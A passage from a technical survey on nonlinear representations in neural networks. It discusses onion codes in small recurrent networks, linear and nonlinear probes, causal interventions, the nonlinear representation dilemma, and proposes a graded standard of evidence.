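| One-dimensional | one line per token, shared by all positions | yes |

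The hidden state is a sum of contributions, one from each pair of token and position. In Garg and colleagues' terms, it therefore has a linear representation of these 270 features, but they are not linearly accessible. A linear probe for "*a* at position 2" would have to return 1 for 0.4*a*, which marks the token at position 2, and 0 for *a*, which marks it at position 1. This is impossible because a linear probe's output for *a* is always 2.5 times its output for 0.4*a*.

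Edits are simple because replacing *a* with *d* at position 2 always moves the state by 0.4(*d* − *a*), whatever the rest of the list contains. Yao and colleagues treat such a constant displacement as a separate version of the linear representation hypothesis. They also warn that researchers sometimes use one vector in two ways, first adding it at full length and then removing its direction from the state, as in a well-known experiment on refusal in chatbots. In an onion code, adding a vector of the right length changes one position, while removing the direction of *a* deletes every *a* in the list.

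The code fails the scaling test from Anthropic's note. Shortening the vector *a* to 0.4*a* makes it stand for the same token one place later, not for a weaker version of that token. The vector's length could be read as an intensity, namely how soon the token should come out, but only if the token occurs once. A count of 1.16 for *c* means that *c* occurs twice, at positions 1 and 3, not that it should come out slightly sooner than with a count of 1.

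Swapping a single position fails because all positions share the same lines. Swapping a single count also fails. Copying the count of *a* from the list *a*, *c*, *c*, *b* into the state for *c*, *a*, *c*, *b* gives 1.16*c* + 1*a* + 0.064*b*, and the toy model then outputs *c*, *a*, *a*, *a*. The counts for any list of four tokens add up to 1.624, so one count can't change unless another does. Swapping all 30 counts works, but it copies the entire list.

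A researcher can therefore use linear tools to write to an onion code but not to read it position by position, which matches the results for the trained networks of size 64.

Using a tool that works in several steps doesn't automatically solve the problem. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder based on matching pursuit, a classical algorithm that finds the direction that best fits a vector, subtracts it and repeats the search on the remainder. It can therefore find features that a single linear step would miss. The method resembles peeling, but standard matching pursuit subtracts the vector's whole component along the chosen direction. With the toy model's perpendicular token vectors, it would find 1.16 for *c*, then 0.4 for *a* and 0.064 for *b*. Someone would still have to work out the positions from these counts.

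### Decay rates that differ between channels

All of this assumes that every channel (each number in the hidden state) decays at the same rate. If the rates differ, as the onion intervention allows, a linear readout may be able to separate the positions.

In the two-token case, suppose the state has two channels with decay rates of 0.4 and 0.2, and that token *a* adds 1 to both while *b* adds nothing. The four lists of length two then have these states:

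| List | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| *ab* | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| *ba* | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *bb* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the channels is 0.2 when the second token is *a* and 0 when it is *b*, so a linear probe with a threshold of 0.1 can now read the second token. The four states now form the corners of a narrow parallelogram instead of lying on a line, and the Othello remedy is possible again.

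Each decay rate adds another set of 30 counts to the description of the state, and a probe needs at least nine different rates to read all nine positions reliably. In lists that contain only *a* and *b*, changing the token at one position moves the state by a fixed vector, so there are nine such vectors. The probe can read a position reliably only if that position's vector changes the score by more than the other eight can together. If the nine vectors were linearly dependent, some weighted sum of them would be zero, and the position with the largest weight could not meet this condition. The vectors must therefore be independent, which is impossible with fewer than nine decay rates.

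A state with 64 channels could easily have nine rates, and then even a code that fits the onion formula perfectly could be linear in the original tokens. The linear probe's failure suggests that the small networks have too few rates for this, or rates that are too close together, but it does not show how many sets of counts would describe their states.

This is harder to predict because the scale in the onion intervention's formula also contains a constant term and a term that grows linearly with position. Even if all channels had the same decay, the state could depend on three quantities for each token: its discounted count, its number of occurrences and the sum of its positions. That makes 90 quantities, more than a linear probe could recover independently from 64 numbers.

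### Phonemes that shrink and turn

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test on a trained network in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*. They studied an LSTM that repeats English words given as phonemes, the separate sounds of speech. The network uses 42 phonemes, has a state of 256 numbers, and learned from the 30,000 most frequent English words. To isolate one phoneme's contribution, they subtracted the network's state before the phoneme from its state after it.

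These contributions became shorter at later positions, as the onion code predicts. Randomly initialized networks of the same design did not show this decline, so the network must have learned it. But the contributions also changed direction. A phoneme's contributions pointed in similar directions at neighbouring positions and were almost perpendicular at distant ones. Momeni and colleagues therefore propose a spiral code, in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and turns at later positions.

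They tested this by adding a vector to the state to replace one phoneme in a real word, which usually produced a made-up word. The onion formula gave the right output in 63% of cases and the spiral formula in 72%. Swapping a subspace for a single position never worked. When the edit turned a made-up word back into a real one, the two formulas were closer, with the onion formula right in 90% of cases and the spiral formula in 93%.

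They did not try to predict the state from discounted counts, but one of their comparisons hints at how many sets it would take. In it, they replaced the onion and spiral formulas with scales fitted separately for each position, and limited how many independent patterns across the channels these scales could combine. With one pattern, position can change only the size of a phoneme's vector (or reverse it), as in the toy model, and 64% of edits succeeded. With two patterns, 72% succeeded, and with eight, 78% did. A vector that shrinks and turns at one fixed rate needs two patterns, because its position weights follow a cosine and a sine.

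One set of counts is therefore unlikely to describe this network fully. Two sets would make 84 numbers, which a linear probe could in principle recover from the network's state. These figures come from single training runs on one network of one size. Momeni and colleagues found that edits succeeded more often when the new word contained only sound sequences that occur in English, so some failures may reflect the decoder's bias toward such sequences rather than the form of the code. The small GRUs learned from random lists and may have a purer onion code.

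### A regression that could settle the question

Csordás and colleagues have published their code, so a researcher could retrain the networks of size 64 and test the counts directly. The test needs two regressions, one in each direction.

The first regression predicts the hidden state from the list, using a separate vector for each of the 270 pairs of token and position and a constant for each list length. If it fails on new lists, the state is not a sum of separate contributions, and no version of the counts can describe it fully. If it succeeds, the fitted vectors show how the code marks position. In a pure onion code, the nine vectors for each token point the same way, and their lengths shrink by the same factors for every token. If the fitted vectors don't follow this pattern, a standard matrix decomposition gives the number of independent patterns across positions, which is also the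 number of sets of counts. A state of 64 numbers can hold two complete sets, while a state of 48 can hold only one.

A good fit in this direction is not enough, because early positions dominate the state. For long lists in the toy model, the first position accounts for 84% of the variation in the state, the second for 13% and the third for 2%. A formula could therefore explain more than 99% of the variation without capturing any token after the third.

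The second regression therefore predicts the 30 counts from the hidden state with one matrix and a bias. The researcher estimates the decay rate on one group of lists, fixes it, and applies the peeling rule to the predicted counts for new lists. The score is the share of lists recovered without error. With a decay of 0.4, the ninth token has a weight of 0.0007, so errors in the counts must stay below about 0.0003. The fit should give small errors in late positions as much importance as large errors in early ones, or the late tokens will have almost no effect on it.

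If this procedure recovers close to 97% of the lists, as the onion probe did, the trained code is linear in the discounted counts. The onion probe doesn't show this, because it uses an MLP to pick the largest token at each step. If the procedure fails but the first regression finds two patterns, the researcher can repeat the procedure with two sets of counts. The networks trained without feedback provide a control. A linear probe can decode most of their lists, so the first regression should find many more patterns in them than in the networks with an onion code.

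## Other candidate cases in trained networks

Researchers have described several other encodings that may be nonlinear. A candidate is nonlinear in the same sense as the onion code if a linear probe fails, a nonlinear probe succeeds on the same hidden states, and no fair restatement of the target makes the linear probe succeed. Most of the candidates below have not yet been tested against these conditions, because the experiments on them measured something else.

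### A label that depends on distance from zero

BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, published a puzzle about a small text classifier. An encoder turns each short text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer MLP turns these into eight yes-or-no labels. The labels record whether the text mentions a number, colour, food, country, person or body part, whether it asks a question, and whether it expresses a sentiment. The classifier gets each label right more than 95% of the time.

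Solvers of the puzzle must find the one label that a linear probe can't read from the second layer's 64 outputs. The network must therefore have been built or chosen to have this property. The puzzle shows that such a code can work, but not that ordinary training tends to produce it.

One solver scored linear and MLP probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random "yes" text above a random "no" text, so guessing gives 0.5. Both kinds of probe scored at least 0.995 on seven of the eight labels. On the remaining label, "country", the linear probe scored 0.487 and the MLP probe 0.987.

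The solver first checked whether "country" was a simple combination of two other labels. The best of the 63 combinations (21 pairs, each joined by "and", "or" or exclusive or) agreed with "country" on 51.2% of texts, so the label is not a function of this kind. This check differs slightly from the Othello remedy, where the readable variable, "mine", was not among the original labels. The equivalent here would be a linear probe for a new variable, such as "exactly one of food and country".

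Assigning each text to the class with the nearer centroid gave an accuracy of 0.495, so texts that mention a country don't gather around a centre of their own. Their hidden states tend to be shorter, and ranking texts by how short their hidden states are gave an AUC of 0.79. The solver then allowed a curved boundary, with the score *h*ᵀ*Ah* + *w*·*h* + *b*, where the matrix *A* adds squares and products of the coordinates. On the eight directions of greatest variation, this score reached 0.973. One axis of *A* had more than three times the weight of any other, and it pointed in nearly the same direction as the linear probe for "food", with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The squared projection onto the food probe alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

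The network therefore uses one axis for two labels. The sign of the projection gives "food", and its distance from zero gives "country":

| Place on the food axis | Food | Country | Exactly one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below zero | no | no | no |
| Just below zero | no | yes | yes |
| Just above zero | yes | yes | no |
| Far above zero | yes | no | yes |

A linear probe can split this line at only one point. That is enough for "food", but "country" needs two splits and "exactly one" needs three. The Othello remedy fails here because any two yes-or-no variables that restate "food" and "country" must include either "country" or "exactly one". It fails for the same reason in the smallest onion code, with two tokens and two positions, which has the same structure. This argument assumes that the information is encoded only along the food axis. The failed linear probe on all 64 numbers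 supports that assumption for "country", and a similar probe for "exactly one" would complete the check.

Other restatements would make the pair linearly readable, but on the evidence so far "country" still counts as a nonlinear encoding. A linear probe with one class for each of the four combinations could tell them apart, but only because every distinct state would have its own label. A researcher could also replace the two labels with a single number that takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 from the top of the table to the bottom. This number is easy to state, and a short rule recovers both labels from it, but the rule has to ignore the sign to find "country", and a linear probe can't do that. The number also has no use outside this network, whereas discounted token counts have been used in language modelling before.

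A shortage of space doesn't explain this code, since the network has 64 numbers for only eight labels. Two rarely active features can share one number if a ReLU decodes them, as in the opposite pairs that small autoencoders learned. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, even the best linear decoder then leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained. In the puzzle, "food" and "country" each apply to about half of the 1,500 texts, and both apply to about a quarter, so the code can't depend on the two rarely occurring together.

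The probe scores also don't show that the later layers read "country" from this axis. If the layers do, moving a hidden state along the axis towards zero, without crossing zero, should turn "country" on and leave "food" unchanged.

### Centroids in place of activations

A researcher who can't find a target variable that makes the encoding linear might instead change what the probe reads. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) proposes looking for features as directions among a network's centroids rather than its activations. Each centroid summarises the function the network applies to inputs near a given point, unlike the centroids in a nearest-centroid classifier, which are class averages.

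In a ReLU network, each input activates some neurons and sets the others to zero. The network applies the same linear function plus a constant to all inputs that activate the same neurons, so the input space divides into regions, each with its own function. This description is exact for ReLU networks and approximate for smoother ones such as transformers. According to *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, inputs that share a feature line up along directions in the space of centroids.

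The puzzle classifier shows why such a change could help. Suppose the states for "country" lie between −1 and 1 on the food axis, and two neurons in the next layer compute ReLU(*p* − 1) and ReLU(−*p* − 1) from the position *p*. The first neuron is active only when *p* is above 1 and the second only when *p* is below −1, so neither is active for "country". A linear rule can now find the label from the sum of the two outputs, although no linear rule could find it from *p*.

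The ReLUs supply the nonlinearity, as they would in an MLP probe, so the centroids can form a linear pattern even if the encoding in the activations is nonlinear. The method has one advantage over an MLP probe: the regions come from the network's own weights rather than from a separately trained decoder. But it provides no new target variable for the original hidden state, so it neither adds nor removes a counterexample.

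### Recalling inputs after a delay

*Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) studies recurrent networks on the delay task, in which a network repeats each input after *k* steps and so has to hold the latest *k* + 1 inputs. Most of the experiments use one number as input at each step and a hidden state of two numbers, so that a plot can show the whole code.

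In the simplest version, the network multiplies its previous state by a matrix *W*ₕ and adds the new input times a vector *w*₀. Repeating this step gives

*h*ₜ = *w*₀*x*ₜ + *w*₁*x*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂*x*ₜ₋₂ + …,

where each vector *w*ₛ is *w*₀ multiplied *s* times by *W*ₕ. The hidden state is thus exactly a sum of past inputs, each in a direction that depends on its age. Training made the matrix shrink and rotate the state, so older inputs spiral into the origin. In an onion code, by contrast, tokens shrink but don't turn.

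A linear readout from two numbers can recover at most two independent inputs exactly. To see what a ReLU can add, suppose each step rotates the state by 120 degrees and shrinks it to 0.9 of its length, and the network should output the input from two steps ago. The table gives the output when memory holds a single input of 1, with the readout scaled so that the correct output is 1.

| Age of the input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
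|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | −0.62 | −0.56 | 1.00 | −0.45 | −0.41 | 0.73 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |

The ReLU removes the negative outputs, so most inputs of the wrong age no longer cause errors. The input from five steps ago still does, because the rotation has brought it back to the readout direction. Faster shrinking would reduce this error. With a factor of 0.5, the output at age 5 would be 0.13.

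The arrangement depends on inputs being rare. If a new input of 1 arrives when the network should output the input from two steps ago, the two contributions sum to 1.00 − 0.62 = 0.38 before the ReLU. With the faster shrinking, the new input would contribute −2, and the ReLU would output 0. Sharma and colleagues found a matching change in networks with a linear recurrence and a ReLU readout. The directions for the latest *k* + 1 inputs covered about 90 degrees when inputs were frequent and about 270 degrees when they were rare. The state also shrank faster when inputs were rare, and the transition between the two arrangements was sharp.

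Networks that also had a ReLU in the recurrence went further, moving every direction except the required one into the region where the readout is zero. They also forgot old inputs abruptly rather than gradually. The best networks with 100 hidden units used the same strategy for 75 features and a delay of two steps, or 225 combinations of feature and age.

In a linear recurrence, the hidden state is additive by construction, although a linear probe can't read every input when inputs can have more ages than the state has dimensions. If only one input is in memory, the direction of the state gives its age and the length gives its strength, as Olah's definition of a linear encoding requires. Two weighted sums of the past inputs, one with cosine weights and one with sine, also describe the two-number state exactly. They are not an admissible recoding, because they are only the hidden state in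 other coordinates and because nobody could recover all the inputs from two numbers when inputs are frequent.

A network with a ReLU in its recurrence is a better candidate for a nonlinear code, because an input has a fixed direction for each age only in the limit of very rare inputs. When inputs overlap, the trace of one may depend on what arrived after it. Sharma and colleagues assume that features are directions, and they measure how those directions are arranged without comparing linear and nonlinear probes. Whether these networks contain a code that stays nonlinear for every choice of target variable is therefore untested.

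### Two memories on a torus

In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) prove that if a recurrent network's inputs vary in *m* independent ways, its states lie on a surface of at most *m* + 1 dimensions, with time as the extra one. In a network that has to remember two inputs in sequence, they found that the states lie on a torus, a surface with one point for every pair of angles. The torus changes shape over time as the network retrieves first one memory and then the other.

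The torus alone doesn't tell us whether the encoding is linear, because a network can place a torus in its hidden state in different ways. Let the two remembered angles be *u* and *v*. With four numbers, cos *u*, sin *u*, cos *v* and sin *v*, each angle has its own circle. A linear probe can read all four coordinates, and a subspace swap can replace either angle. With three numbers, the torus can form the surface of a doughnut:

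(2 + cos *v*) cos *u*, (2 + cos *v*) sin *u*, sin *v*

If the angles are independent and evenly spread, a linear probe explains 89% of the variation in cos *u* but none in cos *v*. A nonlinear decoder can recover cos *v* exactly by subtracting 2 from the length of the vector formed by the first two numbers. The doughnut therefore encodes part of one memory by magnitude, much as the onion code encodes position.

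The change of shape over time adds a second way for a linear probe to fail. The code for a memory might be linear at each moment but change from one moment to the next, so a single probe for all moments would fail, as the probe for black and white did in Othello. A researcher could then restate the target as "the memory due now" and "the memory due later", and would need only the time to translate back. Pellegrino and Chadwick studied how distances on the torus stretch and shrink, which is a different question from whether a linear probe can read the angles. Their network is a plausible place to look for a nonlinear code, and the natural next experiment would be to compare probes at fixed times.

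### Counterexamples and ordered quantities in language models

Barez and colleagues cite six papers as evidence that not all representations in neural networks are linear. One is the original paper on the onion code. Two others describe the weekday circle (Engels and colleagues) and month arithmetic (Feucht and colleagues), but a suitable choice of target variable makes both of these encodings linear, since they are nonlinear only in needing more than one direction per feature.

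The list also includes papers by Tiblias and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues. It combines three kinds of case: nonlinear interactions between features, algorithms that need nonlinear steps, and features that spread over several interacting subspaces. None of these implies that a linear probe fails for every fair choice of target, so being on the list does not show that a case is nonlinear in the same sense as the onion code.

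Quantities with a natural order are a good place to look for magnitude codes, because a longer vector could simply stand for a larger value. Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, represents the number of characters so far in a line of text as a position on a curve, where a change in the count is a change in angle. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three smaller models. They used the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number. The best scores of their linear probes on new data were as follows:

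| Target | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table column (accuracy) | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Indentation (accuracy) | 94.3% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Table row (accuracy) | 74.6% | 82.1% | 80.3% |
| Bracket depth (accuracy) | 53.8% | 52.5% | 57.3% |
| Order of magnitude (variation explained) | 54% | 55% | 69% |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that all these variables are linearly accessible in all three models. Their evidence is convincing for table columns and indentation. For bracket depth, the probes did much better than the 9% expected from guessing among 11 depths, but they were right on at least 99% of the training data, so they had largely memorized it. Bassi and Tomar suspect that the probes relied on which bracket character appeared. The scores for brackets and orders of magnitude don't show whether the models store the rest of the information nonlinearly or not at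 all. Training an MLP probe on the same hidden states would help answer this.

They also replaced a token's values along three directions with those from a token with a different label. This reduced the probes' accuracy at least 28 times as much as the same change along random directions. They point out that the test shows where the information is, but not whether the model uses it, because they measured the probes' answers, not the model's output.

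In Gemma-2-2B, they found that the average hidden states for bracket depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction. This could be a magnitude code, in which the states differ mainly in length, or the states could share a large constant part that hides differences in direction. Even a pure magnitude code would not be a counterexample. If the vector for depth 4 is twice the vector for depth 2, a linear probe along that direction reads the depth correctly.

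A linear probe fails on the onion code only when the state holds several tokens, so a search for similar codes in a language model needs hidden states that hold several items at once. Testing each quantity separately would miss such codes.

### Lists in transformers and state-space models

A transformer's attention mechanism could, in principle, produce an onion code. Each attention head collects information from earlier tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) writes a head's output as a sum *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …, with one vector *v* for each token and positive weights *p* that add up to 1. If each vector depends only on its token and each weight is 0.4 times the one before, the weights for the list *c*, *a*, *c*, *b* are 0.62, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04, and the output is about 0.71*c* +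 0.25*a* + 0.04*b*. This is the state of the onion toy model, apart from a common factor.

Adler and colleagues also add up the attention that a head pays to all occurrences of the same token. When the weights fall steadily with position, this total is a discounted token count, but they use it to predict how a head behaves on average over a body of text. Some heads that depart strongly from this average track position. But a head that responds to position could encode it as a direction, a point on a curve or a length, so finding such a head doesn't show which encoding it uses. The onion example also simplifies real transformers, in which the vectors depend on context after the first layer.

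State-space models are closer to the small recurrent networks, because they carry a state of fixed size from one token to the next. *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) compares them with transformers of similar size, about 150 to 160 million parameters. In one task, the model reads a list of 200 tokens, then reads one of them again and has to output a special token for that token's position in the list. In Mamba2, a state-space model, the learned vectors for these position tokens form a two-dimensional spiral in which neighbouring positions lie side by side. In transformers, the vectors have no such order, with or without an explicit encoding of position.

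The spiral describes how Mamba2 arranges the possible answers in its vocabulary, while an onion code would describe how the hidden state holds the list. The spiral may still resemble the phoneme code that Momeni and colleagues found in an LSTM, because both the angle and the distance from the centre can change with position. The state-space models failed to reach 95% accuracy after 20 million training examples, so the spiral comes from networks that had only partly learned the task.

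Another experiment by Pantazopoulos and colleagues gives less direct evidence about the memory itself. The model had to find a short pattern in a text and output the tokens that followed it. When the pattern was given before the text and occurred in it several times, Mamba2 chose the continuation from the last part of the text in more than 80% of cases. This preference could come from a state in which recent tokens have the largest weight, the reverse of the order in the onion code for the repeat task. It could also come from a model that simply overwrites its earlier answer whenever the pattern recurs. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it remains untested whether Mamba2 stores any list by magnitude.

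## What evidence would show that an encoding is nonlinear

When linear probes fail to read a variable from the hidden state and a nonlinear decoder succeeds, the usual conclusion is that the network encodes the variable nonlinearly. This reasoning gave the wrong answer for OthelloGPT. It depends on several unstated premises, any of which can be false without changing the probe results.

### The premises of the argument

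Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. No linear probe can read the target from the hidden state, however much data it gets.
2. The hidden state holds the target, and the nonlinear decoder only reads it out.
3. No admissible recoding of the target is linearly readable.
4. The network's later steps use the target in this form.

The failure of one linear probe doesn't show that all linear probes fail, because the researcher may have had too little data. With 65 training examples, a linear probe on 64 numbers can almost always fit any assignment of "yes" and "no" labels. It may then fail on new inputs even if a good linear rule exists. The result can also depend on which inputs are tested. Lee and colleagues note that adding and subtracting GloVe word vectors correctly answered 75% of one set of analogy questions, but less than 30% of a larger set.

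Geometry can sometimes rule out a perfect linear probe without more training. A linear probe's score for an average of several states is the average of their scores. If a weighted average of "yes" states coincides with a weighted average of "no" states, a perfect probe would have to give the same point both a positive and a negative score. In the onion toy model, the states for *aa* (1.4) and *bb* (0) average 0.7, and so do those for *ab* (1.0) and *ba* (0.4). No linear probe can therefore separate lists with matching tokens from the others. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find such coincidences in recorded hidden states. Even when one exists, a linear probe could still be right 99% of the time.

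The success of a nonlinear decoder can be even weaker evidence. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely produces different activations for different inputs in every layer. The activations of a whole layer therefore determine the input, so a powerful enough decoder could recover any fact about the input from a network that has learned nothing. A decoder's success is evidence about the encoding only if the decoder's power is limited.

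The third premise failed for OthelloGPT, where "mine" and "yours" turned out to be linearly readable. The fourth can fail because a network may carry information that no later step uses.

### Control tasks

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorising. The researcher gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and they defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, its high accuracy would be weak evidence about how the network encodes parts of speech.

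A control task can detect a probe that memorises labels, but not one that computes the target itself. Suppose the hidden state stores two bits as separate numbers, and a small MLP probe predicts their exclusive or. The probe might be too small to memorise thousands of random labels, so its selectivity would be high. But the probe would have computed the exclusive or itself, and the network might never have done so.

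Other researchers proposed reporting accuracy together with the probe's complexity, measuring how compactly a probe describes the labels, or training probes without labels. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals resolved the debate, because without an accepted theory of how networks encode information, researchers had no principled way to choose a probe. Interventions seemed like a solution because they test what the network does with its hidden state.

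### The nonlinear representation dilemma

Distributed alignment search, the learned swap that Csordás and colleagues used on their recurrent networks, can only rotate the hidden state into new coordinates before the swap. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when any invertible map can replace the rotation. The researcher starts from an algorithm, written as a graph of variables, and assigns each variable its own group of the new coordinates. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

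Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all possible texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
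- The network solves the task.

They prove from these assumptions that, for any algorithm that solves the same task, some invertible map makes every swap succeed. The swaps can copy only values that the network produces on real inputs, with or without earlier swaps.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose there are four inputs, and the map turns each hidden state into two coordinates, *p* and *q*, one for each variable of the algorithm. The map sets both coordinates to the number of the input, so the four states become (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either coordinate alone identifies the input, and therefore the value of any variable. Copying *p* from input 3 into the state for input 1 gives (3, 1). No input produces this point, so the researcher is free to match it to a hidden state that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts.

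There are always enough hidden states to choose from. A small change in a hidden state doesn't alter the network's top answer, so uncountably many states lead to each answer, while the swaps produce only countably many combinations. The finished map is a lookup table of correct answers, and the algorithm's structure comes from the map instead of the network.

Such a map may exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on real networks. In one task, a network with three layers of 16 neurons received two pairs of short vectors and had to answer "yes" if the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. It was right more than 99% of the time. Swaps of the variables "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" worked almost perfectly in every layer with the nonlinear maps, but with rotations they worked much less well in the third layer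 than in earlier ones. With the most flexible map, swaps also worked more than 80% of the time on networks with random weights.

A second task used the Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. After text such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to", the model has to continue with "Ann". The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the two names appear. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet the nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all sizes. The alignment was perfect on models with random weights. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the smaller models or those with random weights.

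Even the nonlinear map failed for one algorithm, which copies the first of the four vectors and then computes the answer in a single step. Swaps based on this algorithm stayed at around 50% accuracy. The map could fit 1,000 training examples with more than 99% accuracy, but it didn't exceed 55% on 1.28 million, probably because it had too little capacity for a lookup table of that size.

Testing the maps on names absent from their training data was more informative than testing them on new sentences with familiar names, because only the new names separated a model that could do the task from one that could not. The maps failed on new names in the random Pythia model with 410 million parameters. In the fully trained version, the nonlinear map remained perfect, and a rotation also did reasonably well.

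Researchers who allow only rotations may miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly. If they allow any invertible map, they can find almost any algorithm they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Why linear maps followed accuracy more closely

The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the names task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the first step. The rotation's score rose roughly with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

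Sutter and colleagues also built networks whose algorithm they knew. The task has two equivalent formulas, "(*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*)" and "*Q* and (*P* or *R*)", where each letter records whether a pair of vectors matches. They trained one network to hold "*P* and *Q*" and "*Q* and *R*" in separate groups of neurons, and another to hold *Q* and "*P* or *R*" in separate groups. With rotations, the formula each network was trained on scored essentially perfectly, while the other formula scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With nonlinear maps, the two formulas scored almost the same.

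A plausible explanation is that a rotation can't store a lookup table. In 16 dimensions it has only 120 independent angles, and it transforms every input the same way. Swaps can therefore succeed on many inputs only if the later layers already respond to the chosen subspace roughly as the algorithm predicts. This explanation is incomplete, because rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too can add something the network had not learned. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take the close match as support for linear representations, but say they can't justify this formally.

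Tests on networks with a known algorithm are also inconclusive, because training put each intermediate result in its own neurons, where a rotation can find it. A fairer test would include networks that store the same results in a known nonlinear code. Rotations might then miss the right algorithm, while a small nonlinear map of the right form should find it.

Some nonlinear methods can still provide evidence despite the theorem. The theorem's map needs a separate entry for each combination of states, while the onion intervention uses one vector for each token and one formula for the scale. A formula with so few adjustable numbers can fail, so its success is informative.

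### How reliable interventions are

An intervention can also mislead because it changes too little or too much. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposed scoring interventions on completeness (*C*), which is how fully they change the target property, and selectivity (*S*), which is how little they change other properties (a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity). Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*), which is low if either score is low. For example, an intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero.

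They measured both scores with separate probes, trained on sentences that the intervention had not used. The model was BERT, an older language model with 12 layers, and the task was to choose the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the other property was whether the noun just before the gap ("keys") is singular or plural. The table gives the scores of three methods in the last layer.

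| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: move the state across linear boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: change the state to alter an MLP probe's answer | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: remove the directions that linear classifiers use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same linear classifiers, so the difference between them comes from how they change the state. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal fails because it creates states that correspond to no sentence. An English subject can change from "boy" to "boys", but it must always be singular or plural.

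In layers 1 to 9, all three nonlinear methods that the researchers tested were more reliable than AlterRep, while AlterRep was best in layers 10 to 12. They say this may be a sign that BERT encodes the relevant properties nonlinearly at first and more linearly later, but that their results neither confirm nor refute the linear representation hypothesis. The evidence for a nonlinear code in the early layers is weak because they tried only one target, the grammatical number of the subject, and measured the effect on BERT's choice of verb only in the last layer.

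*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a survey, warns, based on work of this kind, that more powerful interventions may do more collateral damage, so a change in the model's behaviour may have nothing to do with the target property. Newer methods may reduce the problem. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested its method, HDMI, on two other language models. It reports perfect completeness for HDMI, and higher reliability than AlterRep and two nonlinear methods in all but one group of tests.

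### A graded standard

Several kinds of evidence together can test all four premises, though no single experiment tests them all. The standard below is a proposal based on the errors described above.

1. **Linear methods fail, but a positive control succeeds.** The same methods, with as much data and a hidden state of the same size, must find a code that is known to be linear. This excludes a probe or swap that was too weak or badly trained.
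2. **Admissible recodings fail.** The researcher lists them before the test, which excludes the error of having asked for the wrong variable, as far as the list reaches. It also stops anyone from adding a target afterwards to rescue either conclusion.
3. **A specific decoder with few parameters succeeds on new inputs.** The inputs should differ in kind from the training data, as the unfamiliar names did. The decoder should also fail on random labels and on a network with random weights. This excludes memorising and makes it less likely that the decoder computed the answer itself.
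4. **An intervention beats a matched control.** The control should change the hidden state by the same distance and have as many adjustable numbers, but lack the feature under test. This excludes information that the network doesn't use and effects that come only from damage to the state.
5. **The weights contain a mechanism.** The researcher can trace how the network writes the code and how later steps read it. This excludes an algorithm that exists only in the researcher's map.
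6. **The explanation predicts when the code should disappear.** A change to the task or the network then removes the code as predicted. This excludes a flexible formula that would have fitted any network.

The first two items support only the claim that linear methods can't read the listed targets. The third adds a positive description of the code, and the fourth shows that the network uses it. The last two explain why the code has this form, which is a reason to expect the result to hold beyond the cases tested.

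For the fourth item, researchers should prefer edits that lead to states the network can reach. If an edit to the hidden state is meant to replace the second token of a list, for example, they can run the network on the list with that token replaced and compare the resulting hidden state with the edited one. A match would be stronger evidence than a correct output, which many different states could produce.

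### Applying the standard

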